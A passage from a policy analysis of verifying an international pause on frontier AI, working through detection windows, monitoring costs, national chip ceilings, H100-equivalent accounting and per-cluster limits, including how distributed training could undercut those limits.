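detection delay + response delay < catch-up time.

This applies unless the pause is due to end sooner. Catch-up time is not quite the same as breakout time, since it ends when the follower draws level with the paused leader, whether or not either has a prohibited system. It still sets a deadline for the response. If detection took ten months and restarting took one, the leader would restart a month before the follower caught up.

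Gan then assigns each outcome a payoff, which is the same for both countries.

| Outcome for a country | Payoff |
|---|---|
| Both countries pause | 2.5 |
| It advances secretly and the other does not respond | 3.2 |
| Both countries advance | 1.0 |
| It stays paused while the other advances | 0.6 |

These payoffs assume that survival is worth 1 to a country and strategic control is worth another 4. The two countries split the 4 equally unless only one advances, in which case that country gets all of it. The probability of catastrophe is 10 percent if neither advances, 20 percent if one does and 40 percent if both do. Developing AI subtracts 0.8 from a country's payoff, and pausing subtracts 0.2. A mutual pause is therefore worth 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5, and successful cheating is worth 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 = 3.2. Gan calls the numbers illustrative and says no evidence guides the values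 for survival and control.

A country that catches the other cheating can restart its own programme and get 1.0, or keep waiting and get 0.6. It will restart, so a cheater who is caught in time also ends up with 1.0. Let q be the probability of being caught in time. Cheating doesn't pay if

1.0q + 3.2(1 − q) ≤ 2.5,

which requires q to be at least 0.7 / 2.2, or about 32 percent.

This probability determines how much monitoring is needed. Gan assumes that monitoring uncovers cheating at a constant average rate of m findings a month. The chance of at least one finding in a window of w months is then 1 − e^(−mw), where w is the catch-up time minus the response delay. A 32 percent chance requires mw = 0.383. If the leader can restart immediately, the window is 12 months and m must be at least 0.0319. At that rate, inspectors would take 31 months on average to uncover a violation, much longer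 than the window. This can still deter a cheater because the loss from being caught (1.5) is about twice the gain from cheating undetected (0.7).

But a country will refuse to join if monitoring costs it more than the agreement is worth. Gan assumes that monitoring at a rate of m findings a month costs each country 27m. A mutual pause is worth 1.5 more to each country than a race, so the highest rate either would pay for is m = 1.5 / 27, or 0.0556 findings a month.

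A shorter window requires more monitoring. At 0.383 / 0.0556 = 6.89 months, which Gan calls the critical window, the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs exactly as much as the countries are willing to pay. With a shorter window, they could still deter cheating, but they would be better off racing than paying for the monitoring.

This figure depends heavily on the assumed cost of monitoring. Halving the cost halves the critical window to about 3.4 months. Doubling it raises the window to 13.8 months, which is longer than the follower's catch-up time and rules out an agreement. A doubled cost may be plausible, because Gan counts only the resources spent on monitoring. Daley argues that inspections can also expose how a country organises its AI research and where its computing bottlenecks are, and that better analysis of inspection data makes such leaks harder to prevent.

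The critical window also depends on the stakes. If the leader could expect 60 percent of strategic control in a race instead of half, the follower would gain less from the pause and the window would lengthen to 11.15 months. Response time is added to the window in every case, so with a two-month response delay the baseline catch-up time must be at least 8.89 months. Catch-up time gets shorter during a pause if computing power keeps growing.

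I am wary of treating 6.89 months as an estimate for a real treaty, and two of Gan's own checks support that caution.

When Gan replaces the assumed risks with those from a simulation in which racing ends in catastrophe 80 percent of the time, the leader would rather keep waiting than carry out its threat to restart. The follower then has nothing to fear from being caught, so no amount of monitoring deters it. The threat becomes credible only after about six months of safety research during the pause.

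The other check is how much the violator gains by overtaking the leader. Gan's game treats being overtaken as a strategic loss in itself. In the underlying simulation, however, a leader that pauses for the full three years while the follower cheats still reaches the most advanced AI first, because the leader's research is much faster. If all that matters is who reaches it first, the follower gains little from a temporary lead.

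### Deterring a violation and stopping one

At the minimum level of monitoring that deters cheating, a country that cheats anyway has a 68 percent chance of succeeding. This is no problem in the game, where both countries know the odds and neither cheats. But a real government might still cheat because it misjudges the odds, values power more than the model assumes or is desperate.

Under Gan's formula, keeping the chance of success below a tolerated level β requires m to be at least ln(1/β) / w. For a 5 percent chance and a 12-month window, that is 0.25 findings a month, nearly eight times the rate needed for deterrence and over four times the most the countries would accept, 0.0556. The alternative is a longer window. The next table applies the formula to that maximum rate.

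| Window for detection | Chance that a violation succeeds |
|---|---|
| 6.9 months | 68% |
| 12 months | 51% |
| 24 months | 26% |
| 36 months | 14% |
| 54 months | 5% |

On these assumptions, a year of warning would stop only about half of all attempts, and the two to three years in the September proposal would stop roughly three-quarters to six-sevenths. Stopping 95 percent would take four and a half years of warning, plus the time needed to respond.

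MIRI distinguishes between deterrence by punishment, which threatens severe penalties, and deterrence by denial, which prevents the violation from succeeding. Harsher punishment can shorten the warning period needed to deter. If a cheater's payoff when caught were 0 instead of 1.0, a 22 percent chance of being caught would be enough to deter cheating, and the critical window would fall to about 4.4 months. But a violator who ignored the threat would have an even better chance of finishing, because inspectors would have less time to find the project.

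The warning period an agreement needs therefore depends on what its members fear. If they mainly want to prevent a rival from gaining a temporary lead, a period long enough to deter attempts may be acceptable. If they think the prohibited system could kill everyone, as MIRI does, they need enough time to stop any attempt before it succeeds.

Even then they have to decide what chance of failure to accept, which no technical calculation can settle. In 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a ban on nuclear tests, and the United States asked for seven. Daley describes both numbers as political judgements about how much uncertainty to accept. The two governments never agreed on a number, and the treaty they signed that year did not ban underground tests, which were the kind that needed the inspections.

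Better monitoring would let states keep more chips for the same level of risk. If inspectors uncover a violation every 18 months on average, which is the most monitoring that Gan's countries would pay for, holding a violator's chance of success to 10 percent requires a window of about 41 months. If cheaper technology brought the average down to four months, a window of about nine months would be enough. In the example of a 10²⁶ FLOP run with an immediate response, the shorter window would raise the number of chips a state could keep from about 1,800 to 8,200.

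## Calculating a national chip ceiling

All the chip numbers so far come from one division. A chip's speed multiplied by its utilisation gives the work it really does each second, and multiplying again by the target warning period gives the work it can do before time runs out. To get the number of chips a state may hold, divide the endpoint compute by that amount:

chip ceiling = endpoint compute ÷ (speed per chip × utilisation × target warning period)

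This example uses an endpoint of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP and a target breakout time of one year, or about 31.5 million seconds. It also uses the 40 percent utilisation that Berg and Ho (2025) assume in *How big could an "AI Manhattan Project" get?*, a little less than the 50 percent in the earlier examples. At that rate, an H100 working with 16-bit numbers performs 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, or 1.26 × 10²² a year. Dividing the endpoint by this yearly total gives the state a ceiling of about 40,000 H100-equivalents. With 8-bit numbers, each chip performs twice as many operations, so the ceiling falls to about 20,000.

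The run therefore takes about 40,000 chip-years at 16-bit precision, where a chip-year is the work one H100 does in a year at 40 percent utilisation. A state with 80,000 chips would finish in six months, and one with 480,000 in a month. Few published proposals carry the calculation this far, so any figure below without a source is calculated from these assumptions.

The endpoint is still a placeholder, but it corresponds to a real model. Epoch AI estimates that the American company xAI used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train Grok 4, which it released in July 2025. In 2026, Epoch AI still lists this as the largest known training run, though larger ones have probably taken place without published figures. The compute used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. Another year at that pace would bring the largest run to 2.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, and using that as the endpoint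 would give a ceiling of 200,000 chips. On the other hand, algorithms have improved since Grok 4, so a violator who used 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in late 2026 would get a stronger model than xAI did.

Berg and Ho use the same formula in the other direction, to estimate how large a training run the United States could manage by the end of 2027 if the government pooled the country's AI chips. They assume 27 million H100-equivalents running for 100 days. With 8-bit numbers, the formula gives 1.9 × 10²⁹ FLOP, close to the 2 × 10²⁹ at the top of their post, though a later passage gives 3 × 10²⁹. Those chips could finish the 40,000 chip-years in this example in about 13 hours.

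### What the basic formula leaves out

A real project involves more than one training run. Developers test ideas on small models first, and some of the large runs fail. OpenAI divided its computing power about evenly between research and serving customers in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). In 2024, most of its research computing power went to experiments rather than final training runs, and Epoch sees the same pattern at other AI companies.

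"Most" means at least half, so a violator that worked like OpenAI would need at least twice the compute of the final run, and the ceiling could rise to 80,000 chips. If the final run were only a quarter of the total, the ceiling could rise to 160,000. But a violator may need fewer experiments than OpenAI, because some of OpenAI's experiments are for models it hasn't built yet, and a violator can copy methods that others have tested. It can also run many experiments before the breach, while they are still legal, and only those it has to run afterwards add to the warning time.

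Failed runs probably matter less. Engineers save the weights regularly during training, so a crash usually sets them back hours or days. If they discovered halfway through a run that it had been flawed from the start, they would have to do one and a half runs in total, and the ceiling could be 60,000 chips.

Developers also use existing models to write text and solve problems for a new model to learn from. As a rule of thumb, generating a token (a word or part of one) takes 2 operations per weight, and training on it takes 6. If a model of the same size wrote all the training data, generating it would add a third to the compute, and the ceiling would rise to about 53,000. If the developers discarded nine of every ten attempts, the ceiling would rise to about 173,000. A violator could easily prepare for this step too, by stockpiling training data in advance. That looks much like running a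 model for customers, and many agreements would allow both.

Bringing chips together and connecting them also takes time. Berg and Ho note that xAI built its first Colossus cluster in just over four months, and that people in the industry would consider 16 months very impressive for a similar project. Four months of building would leave eight for the run, so the same one-year target would allow 60,000 chips. If building took 16 months, it alone would take longer than the warning period, so the formula would set no limit.

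However, a state that already has its chips in one place skips this step. A Huawei-owned data centre in Inner Mongolia holds about 81,000 H100-equivalents, twice the ceiling, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*. It would complete the run in about six months with 16-bit numbers, or three months with 8-bit numbers.

These corrections all raise the ceiling, but new chips lower it, because a violator can keep making and buying them after the breach. Chips that arrive at a steady rate over the year are available for half the year on average, so the ceiling falls by one for every two chips a year that a state can make or buy, and reaches zero at 80,000 a year.

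Huawei already makes far more than that. Voronoi, a site that publishes data charts, puts its shipments in the last quarter of 2025 at 132,000 H100-equivalents. A state that started with no AI chips and received them at this rate would reach the endpoint in less than five months. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* says that delivered chips can take weeks or months to start running in a data centre. A three-month installation delay would bring the total to nearly eight months.

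Huawei might produce less in a crisis, because it depends partly on foreign memory chips. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that Huawei will make less than 4 percent as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps around 1 percent by 2028 if it can't get foreign memory. Even 1 percent of Nvidia's output in late 2025 would be about 118,000 H100-equivalents a year, enough to take a state from nothing to the endpoint in just under ten months. A ceiling on chips therefore also needs some control over chip factories, which MIRI's draft includes.

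The table applies each correction separately to the 16-bit ceiling.

| Correction | Assumption | One-year ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 40,000 |
| 8-bit numbers | Each chip is twice as fast | 20,000 |
| Experiments after the breach | As much compute as the final run | 80,000 |
| A failed run | Half a run lost | 60,000 |
| Training data generated after the breach | A third of the final run | 53,000 |
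| Gathering and connecting chips | 4 months | 60,000 |
| New chips during the breakout | 40,000 a year, usable at once | 20,000 |

To combine them, let W be the final run in chip-years, x the extra compute as a multiple of that run, g the years spent gathering chips, r the number of new chips a year and T the target warning period in years. The chips then work from g to T, while their number keeps growing, and the ceiling is

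W(1 + x) / (T − g) − r(T + g) / 2.

Suppose the violator uses 8-bit numbers (W = 20,000), devotes as much compute to experiments as to the final run, needs two months to gather its chips and gets 40,000 new ones a year. The ceiling is then about 25,000 chips, so the corrections mostly cancel out.

That is partly luck, because the ceiling depends on the assumptions. It is 240,000 chips with 16-bit numbers, a final run that makes up a quarter of the total, four months of gathering and no new chips. It falls to 10,000 with 8-bit numbers, no work beyond the final run, no gathering and 20,000 new chips a year.

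I would set the ceiling near the lower figure. Most of the corrections that raise it add time for work a violator can finish before breaking the agreement, and a government planning a breach has strong reason to do that. The agreement's designers could count four months for gathering chips if it required chips to be kept apart and inspectors could verify this. Without such a rule, they would be relying on the violator to be badly prepared.

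### An endpoint known only to a factor of ten

The corrections can change the ceiling by up to a factor of 24. The endpoint could be wrong by more than that, and because the ceiling is proportional to the endpoint, it would be wrong by the same factor. The table shows what would happen if the designers assumed an endpoint of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP and allowed 40,000 chips, but the assumption turned out to be wrong.

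| True endpoint (FLOP) | Breakout time with 40,000 chips | Ceiling that would have given one year |
|---|---|---|
| 5 × 10²⁴ | 4 days | 400 |
| 5 × 10²⁵ | 5 weeks | 4,000 |
| 5 × 10²⁶ | 1 year | 40,000 |
| 5 × 10²⁷ | 10 years | 400,000 |
| 5 × 10²⁸ | 100 years | 4 million |

The states have given up chips they could have kept in the lower rows, while in the upper rows breakout would take less than the year they expect.

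Allowing for a tenfold error, which earlier turned a one-year minimum into a ten-year target, would cut the ceiling to 4,000 chips. If designers knew the endpoint only to within a factor of 100, the ceiling would have to be 400 chips, about as many as 25 well-funded university labs own together. The margin should be applied only once, through either a longer target or a lower endpoint. Applying a tenfold margin to both would make the ceiling ten times too strict.

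Better information about the chips would do little to reduce the total error. If the error in the endpoint is independent of the error in everything else, the squares of their logarithms add. An error of a factor of ten in the endpoint and a combined factor of two in the speed, utilisation and number of chips would give a total factor of about 11. Eliminating the chip error would only reduce this to ten.

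### A limit the United States once set for other countries

The United States has already written national limits of about this size for other countries. On 13 January 2025, a week before leaving office, the Biden administration announced a Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion. *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*, a summary by the law firm Perkins Coie, explains that the framework divided the world into three groups. Companies from 18 allies and partners could get chips fairly freely; China, Russia, Iran and other countries under US arms restrictions could expect a refusal; and every other country got a quota.

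The quota was 790 million units of "total processing performance", which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it operates on. An H100 performs 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, so it counts as about 15,800 units, and the quota was equivalent to about 50,000 H100s. A country could double its quota by giving the US government certain assurances.

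The framework's stated aim was to keep the American lead in AI while preventing misuse of the most advanced chips and models. Any limit on chips implies a warning period, although the framework did not start from one. If the endpoint is 40,000 chip-years, a country with 50,000 chips has a breakout time of nearly ten months at 16-bit precision and nearly five at 8-bit. Both times are half as long for a country with the double quota.

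The framework also restricted exports of the weights of closed models (those whose weights aren't published) if training had taken more than 10²⁶ operations. According to Perkins Coie, this was roughly double the training compute of the most advanced models of the time. A country with 50,000 chips could have trained such a model itself in one to two months, so the chip quota would have been much too high if the aim had been to stop other countries from having these models.

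Even as a limit on chips, the quota had large gaps. It covered exports during a given period, so chips that a country already had didn't count. Small orders were also exempt. Each buyer could import about 1,700 high-end chips a year this way, so 30 buyers could together have imported as many as the whole national quota. Large American cloud companies could also apply for a status that let them put up to 7 percent of their total AI computing power in any one of these countries. A company with 2 million H100-equivalents could have placed 140,000 of them there, nearly three times the quota. The company would have owned those chips, but in a breakout, ownership matters less than which government has physical access to them.

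The Trump administration dropped the framework in May 2025, just before companies had to comply with it. It would have been a fairly easy test of whether governments can enforce a national quota, because it only slowed future imports, while a ceiling would require the United States and China to give up nearly all the chips they already have.

### The stocks of late 2026

No one publishes an official count of AI chips by country, so current stocks have to be estimated. According to Epoch AI, chip companies had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, and perhaps 16 million of these were running, if chips take three months to go from sale to operation. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reported in November 2026 that computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold in a year. At that rate, about 42 million H100-equivalents would be running at the end of 2026.

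Projecting from quarterly sales gives nearly the same total. Voronoi's figures imply that the main chip companies shipped about 4.5 million H100-equivalents in the last quarter of 2025. Quarterly sales have grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Josh You in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*. If that growth continued, the companies would sell about 22 million in the first three quarters of 2026. Adding the earlier 20 million again gives 42 million.

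Epoch AI estimates from customs records that the United States received 72 percent of the AI computing power added since 2022 and China about 10 percent, including the chips China makes itself. Applying these shares to 42 million H100-equivalents gives the United States about 30 million and China about 4.2 million. The ratio is a little over seven to one, lower than Parrack's nine to one. It seems to be growing, since the American share of new computing power rose to 78 percent in the first half of 2026, according to the Taiwanese news report *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026).

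The Chinese figure is the less certain of the two. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* added up every source of chips it could find and got 2.8 million H100-equivalents, at a time when the world total was about 20 million. Roughly 460,000 came from legal imports, 450,000 from smuggling and 900,000 from Chinese manufacturers. The other million were in foreign data centres, where Chinese companies could use them over the internet. Without those, China had about 1.8 million, which fits Epoch's share of 10 percent. ChinaTalk's 90 percent range for the full figure was 1.8 to 4.8 million. That range is 3 million chips wide, or 75 times the 40,000-chip ceiling, which suggests how hard it would be to check a declaration.

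To reach 40,000 chips, the United States would have to give up 749 of every 750 and China 104 of every 105. The formula gives both countries the same ceiling because it depends on what a violator needs, not on what a country has now. The next table shows how much each would give up with higher endpoints.

| Endpoint (FLOP) | One-year ceiling | Share the US would give up | Share China would give up |
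|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 10²⁶ | 40,000 | 99.9% | 99% |
| 5 × 10²⁷ | 400,000 | 98.7% | 90% |
| 5 × 10²⁸ | 4 million | 87% | 5% |
| 5 × 10²⁹ | 40 million | None | None |

In the third row, China could keep almost all its chips while the United States gave up 26 million. Each government would therefore have a stake in the estimate of the endpoint, whatever it believed about AI. A high estimate would benefit China relative to the United States.

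With their current chip stocks, the United States could do the 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP run in about 12 hours and China in three and a half days, if each could use all of its chips at once. Nobody can yet train one model on every chip in a country, but a single very large data centre would be enough. Epoch AI estimates that the Inner Mongolia site has 7 percent of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre. Colossus 2 should therefore have well over a million H100-equivalents and be able to finish the run alone in less than two weeks.

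An estimate by Lee (2025), in *Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, is consistent with this. Lee calculated that the largest data centre of December 2025 could do more than 20 training runs the size of GPT-4's every month, and expected Colossus 2 to more than double this by the end of 2026. Training GPT-4 took about 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so at that rate Colossus 2 would finish the run in the example in at most 18 days.

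A 40,000-chip ceiling would limit a whole country to a small fraction of the computing power that one company already uses. At the end of 2025, OpenAI used about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, half of them to serve around a billion people. At the same level of service, 40,000 chips could serve about 46 million people, but this would take the entire national stock and leave nothing for research or other companies.

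Governments might prefer to store their spare chips, as Iran did with its spare centrifuges, rather than destroy them, but a violator could reinstall them. If the United States kept 40,000 chips running and could bring back 1 percent of its 30 million chips every month, its breakout time would be about seven weeks. Storing chips helps only if the violator can't get at them, for instance because they are in another country, or if other states can destroy them in time.

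It is hard to imagine either government accepting cuts this large, which a one-year ceiling would require for an endpoint of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, but that doesn't make the calculation wrong. If the endpoint is that low, a ceiling that required smaller cuts would leave days or weeks of warning, and the states would need another way to stop a violator, such as the ability to shut down its data centres at once.

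### Counting different chips in one unit

According to the Taiwanese report, China has about 18 percent of the world's AI chips but only 10 percent of the computing power. The average chip in China is therefore about half as powerful as the average chip elsewhere. A ceiling on the number of chips would treat the two as equal, and it would encourage every state to replace its old chips with the fastest ones it could get. Heinonen and Henderson wanted to limit Iran's total enrichment capacity for a similar reason.

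H100-equivalents are meant to solve this problem. Epoch AI takes a chip's top speed on 8-bit numbers from the manufacturer's specifications and divides it by the H100's, which is 1,979 trillion operations a second according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*. Google's TPUv7 is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100 by this measure, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* says the choice of 8-bit numbers seldom affects the comparison, because most chips speed up in proportion when the numbers get shorter. It also calls the unit "an imperfect proxy", since chips don't always perform as well in practice as their specifications suggest.

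Nvidia's H20 shows how inaccurate H100-equivalents can be as a proxy. To comply with American export rules that limited arithmetic speed, Nvidia gave the chip a slow processor but very fast memory. According to ChinaTalk, China bought about 1.5 million H20s. These count as only 224,000 H100-equivalents, or about 0.15 each. But running a model depends heavily on how fast a chip can fetch the weights from memory, and according to ChinaTalk, the H20 is arguably better at this than the H100.

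Under a ceiling of 40,000 H100-equivalents, a state could hold 267,000 H20s. These would be no better than 40,000 H100s for ordinary training, which is usually limited by arithmetic speed, but they might outperform 267,000 H100s at running models. A violator could use them to generate training data, or for reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts at a task and learns from the ones that succeed. The larger the share of the work that involves running models, the more the ceiling understates what the state can do.

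This gap is growing. Epoch reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. If a state had kept its total in H100-equivalents constant but changed its mix of chips as the rest of the world did, it could have run about 77 percent more agents by the end of that year without exceeding its ceiling.

For Huawei's chips, the unit may instead overstate computing power. ChinaTalk counts each Ascend 910C as 0.77 of an H100, but says it is an open question how good the chips and their software are. If they reach only half of their stated performance, China has less usable computing power than its count suggests, and it would presumably ask for a larger allowance. Other states might reply that better software could later make up the difference without any new chips. Inspectors could settle part of this by running the same test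 programs on every type of chip, but each government would want to choose the programs.

Another option is to rate each chip by whatever it does best, so that one with fast memory but slow arithmetic wouldn't count as slow. American export rules already cover memory speed as well as arithmetic. Rating chips this way would be safer for a breakout calculation, and it would also change how the burden is divided between the two countries. If an H20 counted as one H100 instead of 0.15, China's stock would rise on paper by nearly 1.3 million H100-equivalents, almost a third of the total.

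## Limits on single clusters, and undeclared chips

Inspectors have to find chips before they can count them, and chips are easier to find when many are kept together. Scher and colleagues think data centres with 100,000 H100-equivalents are easy to find, and that those with 10,000 probably are too. They are unsure about 1,000, and expect the search to become quite difficult below 100. Inspectors could count 40,000 chips kept in four large buildings, but probably not if a state scattered them in 2,500 groups of 16.

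A national ceiling therefore needs a limit per site, above which the owner must declare the cluster and let inspectors monitor it. A lower limit reduces what a violator can do with one exempt cluster, but it gives inspectors more sites to look for.

### Sixteen chips

MIRI chose its limit of 16 H100-equivalents to fit its limits on training runs. Developers may train models with less than 10²² FLOP without permission. Between 10²² and the prohibition at 10²⁴, they must report the run in advance, hand over the code and get written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. For further training of models that existed before the agreement, the prohibition starts at 10²³, because many of those models are already public and nobody can recall them.

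An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second with 8-bit numbers and 50 percent utilisation. Sixteen of them reach 10²² FLOP in about a week, 10²³ in ten weeks and 10²⁴ in two years. The owner of an exempt cluster could therefore break the reporting rule within days but would need two years to complete a prohibited run, which is the closest the draft comes to a breakout time.

The draft counts chips as one cluster if they are in the same room, if the links between them carry more than 25 gigabits a second, or if their owners connect them to work on the same job. It also limits an exempt cluster's memory to that of 16 H100s (1,280 gigabytes). This partly deals with the problem of the H20, Nvidia's slow chip with fast memory. Under the speed limit alone, an exempt cluster could contain 107 H20s, but each has more memory than an H100, so the memory limit keeps the number below 16.

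States would have 120 days to find their larger clusters, move them into declared facilities and register them. Some of the runs the agreement is meant to prevent would take much less time. An undeclared cluster of 10,000 H100s could do about 10²⁶ FLOP in 120 days, a hundred times the prohibited amount. Scher and colleagues also describe a staged version, with ten days for sites above 100,000 chips and another 30 for those above 10,000. Staging would shorten the deadline for the most dangerous sites, though they warn that it could give states more opportunities to hide chips.

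One reader of the draft thought a limit of 16 chips was too strict. The largest known training run took 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and by the reader's calculation 16 H100s would need 1,981 years to repeat it. Since no existing model had caused a catastrophe, the reader proposed a limit at which a cluster would need about 50 years to match that run. Allowing for a tenfold improvement in algorithms, the reader arrived at 64 chips.

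MIRI replied that the draft prohibits runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, not 5 × 10²⁶, and that the calculation should use 8-bit numbers. These two changes account for the whole disagreement. The prohibited run is 500 times smaller and the chips are twice as fast with 8-bit numbers, so the time falls from 1,981 years to just under two. With 64 chips, it would be six months.

The reader's allowance for better algorithms also looks small for 50 years. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, cite an estimate that algorithmic efficiency triples every year. At that rate, a tenfold improvement takes about two years. An agreement might slow this progress by restricting research, but it would have to slow it enormously for the 64-chip limit to last.

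On the other hand, another reader pointed out that 16 chips don't have enough memory to train a frontier model in the ordinary way. As a rule of thumb, training takes 16 bytes of memory per weight, which covers the weight itself and the records the training program keeps about it. The chips' combined 1,280 gigabytes is therefore enough for about 80 billion weights, while the largest models have trillions.

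### Limits a thousand times higher

The physicist Anthony Aguirre proposes much looser limits in *How to not build AGI*, a chapter of his 2025 essay *Keep the Future Human*. No model could use more than 10²⁷ FLOP in total, and no AI system could run faster than 10²⁰ FLOP/s. The total includes preparing the training data and training any larger model that helped generate that data, so a developer couldn't get around the cap by moving work into those steps.

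Keep the Future Human's *Appendixes* add a threshold for clusters. Any group of chips with fast links and a combined speed above 10¹⁸ FLOP/s would need regular permission from a remote "governor" to keep computing. Aguirre puts this threshold at very roughly 1,000 H100s, or 100 of Nvidia's newer B200s.

The table shows how long a cluster of each size would take on its own, assuming 8-bit numbers and 50 percent utilisation. It leaves out the memory limit.

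| Cluster | 10²⁴ FLOP | 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 10²⁷ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 H100s (MIRI's limit for exempt clusters) | 2 years | 990 years | 1,980 years |
| 64 H100s (the reader's proposal) | 6 months | 250 years | 500 years |
| 1,000 H100s (Aguirre's threshold for remote permission) | 12 days | 16 years | 32 years |
| 100,000 H100s (Aguirre's maximum speed) | 3 hours | 8 weeks | 4 months |

A 1,000-chip cluster would take 32 years to reach Aguirre's cap on training, much longer than the two years in MIRI's draft. The difference arises because Aguirre's cap is a thousand times higher than MIRI's 10²⁴ FLOP. If 10²⁴ FLOP is already dangerous, the warning time for the same cluster is 12 days.

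A cluster of 100,000 H100s would reach the cap in four months, and a bigger one could reach it sooner, since Aguirre's speed limit applies to running models and not to training them. For clusters this large, the safeguard is the governor, who can stop the chips by withholding permission. The chips' speed doesn't matter much unless a state finds a way around the governor, in which case the other states have four months at most.

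Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that controls of this kind would take two to five years to develop if they had to withstand a capable state trying to avoid being caught. Their draft instead relies on putting the chips in known buildings, where inspectors can watch them and other states can disable them.

The campaign group ControlAI favours a more centralised system in its plan *A Narrow Path*. Keep the Future Human describes it as a single international body controlling all frontier development, with outright prohibitions instead of graduated limits. The plan aims to prevent superintelligence for at least 20 years, but that is how long the whole system should last, not a breakout time. If designers wanted an exempt cluster to take 20 years to reach its endpoint, it could have about 800 H100s for an endpoint of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, or one H100 for 10²⁴ FLOP.

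### A thousand clusters working together

All these times assume that the cluster works alone. A thousand exempt clusters hold 16,000 chips and cost around $500 million, which is not much for a large state. MIRI's draft forbids owners from connecting them for a shared job, but the ban only helps if inspectors notice violations. If the clusters worked together as efficiently as a single site, they would finish a run of 10²⁴ FLOP in 17 hours, instead of the two years one cluster would take. They would do 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in a year, so the exempt chips alone would use up the national ceiling.

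Chips split among several clusters would lose some efficiency in practice. In ordinary training, each group of chips works on its own share of the data, and after every step all the groups exchange their corrections to the weights, one for every weight. A step may take only a second or so, so over slow links the chips would spend most of their time waiting for these exchanges to finish.

A method called DiLoCo (short for "distributed low-communication") avoids most of this. Each group trains its own copy of the model for many steps before the groups exchange and combine their changes. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) gives the connection speed needed between two data centres to train a model with 5 billion weights, if a step takes one second. Ordinary training needs 183 gigabits a second to keep the chips busy 90 percent of the time, while the newer method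 needs 3, or 0.75 if the groups also compress what they send.

MIRI's limit of 25 gigabits a second would therefore catch ordinary training but miss DiLoCo. Scher and colleagues chose the figure partly because it is faster than internet connections outside data centres, so ordinary owners wouldn't break the rule by accident. Larger models need faster connections because they have more data to exchange. But a small cluster also takes longer over each step, so exchanges are less frequent. If a step takes five seconds instead of one, the required speed falls to about a fifth.

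Engineers have used the method to train a model with 12 billion weights across four regions of the United States, over links of 2 to 5 gigabits a second. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) reports that the result was as good as training in a single data centre. If one site fails, the run loses only that site's latest work, so governments would find it harder to stop a prohibited run by disabling a few sites.

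Four regions are far fewer than 1,000 small clusters, however. *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (2026) reports that DiLoCo can do better than ordinary training with only a few groups, but that for the same number of FLOP, the results get worse as engineers add groups or let them work longer between exchanges. A violator with 1,000 exempt clusters would have to do both.

Each group must also hold a complete copy of the model in memory, which is why Scher and colleagues included memory in their limit. At the common ratio of about 20 training tokens per weight, a run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP produces a model of about 2 trillion weights, roughly 25 times too large for an exempt cluster. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP produces a model of about 90 billion weights, which is only slightly too large. The memory limit therefore seriously hinders a frontier run but only weakly hinders the smaller runs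 that MIRI wants to prevent.

The largest successful decentralised run has reached about 0.1 percent of the scale of a frontier model, according to Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*. If a frontier model takes 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, that run used about 5 × 10²³ FLOP, half the amount MIRI would prohibit.

Scher and Thiergart expect a state to accept the loss of efficiency. In their example, a violator splits 100,000 H100s among 20 sites of 5,000. Even if this made the run 30 percent more expensive, they argue, a government that wanted to break an agreement could easily afford it. The 30 percent is only an illustration, and the loss would presumably be greater for 1,000 sites than for 20. The next table shows how different losses would change the time that 1,000 exempt clusters need, again leaving out the memory limit.

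| Efficiency compared with a single site | 10²⁴ FLOP | 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 17 hours | 1 year |
| 77% (30% more compute) | 23 hours | 15 months |
| 10% | 1 week | 10 years |
| 1% | 10 weeks | 99 years |

A heavy loss of efficiency would restore plenty of warning for a frontier run, but not for a run of 10²⁴ FLOP, where the two years of warning would shrink to ten weeks even at 1 percent efficiency. To keep the two years, the draft would need to limit the number of exempt clusters a state can have as well as the size of each.

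Scher and colleagues say the limit might have to fall to 8 chips. But a state with 16,000 exempt chips could then split them into 2,000 clusters of 8 instead of 1,000 clusters of 16. It would lose some efficiency and have twice as many sites to hide, but it would keep all its chips.

Designers could instead count exempt chips towards the ceiling. Suppose inspectors can't rule out 1,000 exempt clusters, and engineers estimate that these would be half as efficient as a single site. The clusters would then count as 8,000 chips. In the main example, the one-year ceiling is 20,000 chips with 8-bit numbers, so 12,000 would be left for declared facilities.

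Phones and home computers are the extreme case of undeclared chips, since nobody proposes to put them all in monitored buildings. The AI Futures Project estimates that training one frontier model would take 5 to 10 percent of the world's phones and computers. Astral Codex Ten argues that no government could recruit that many devices in secret. The plan still treats consumer hardware as a risk if production roughly doubles, which at present rates would happen in the mid-2030s.

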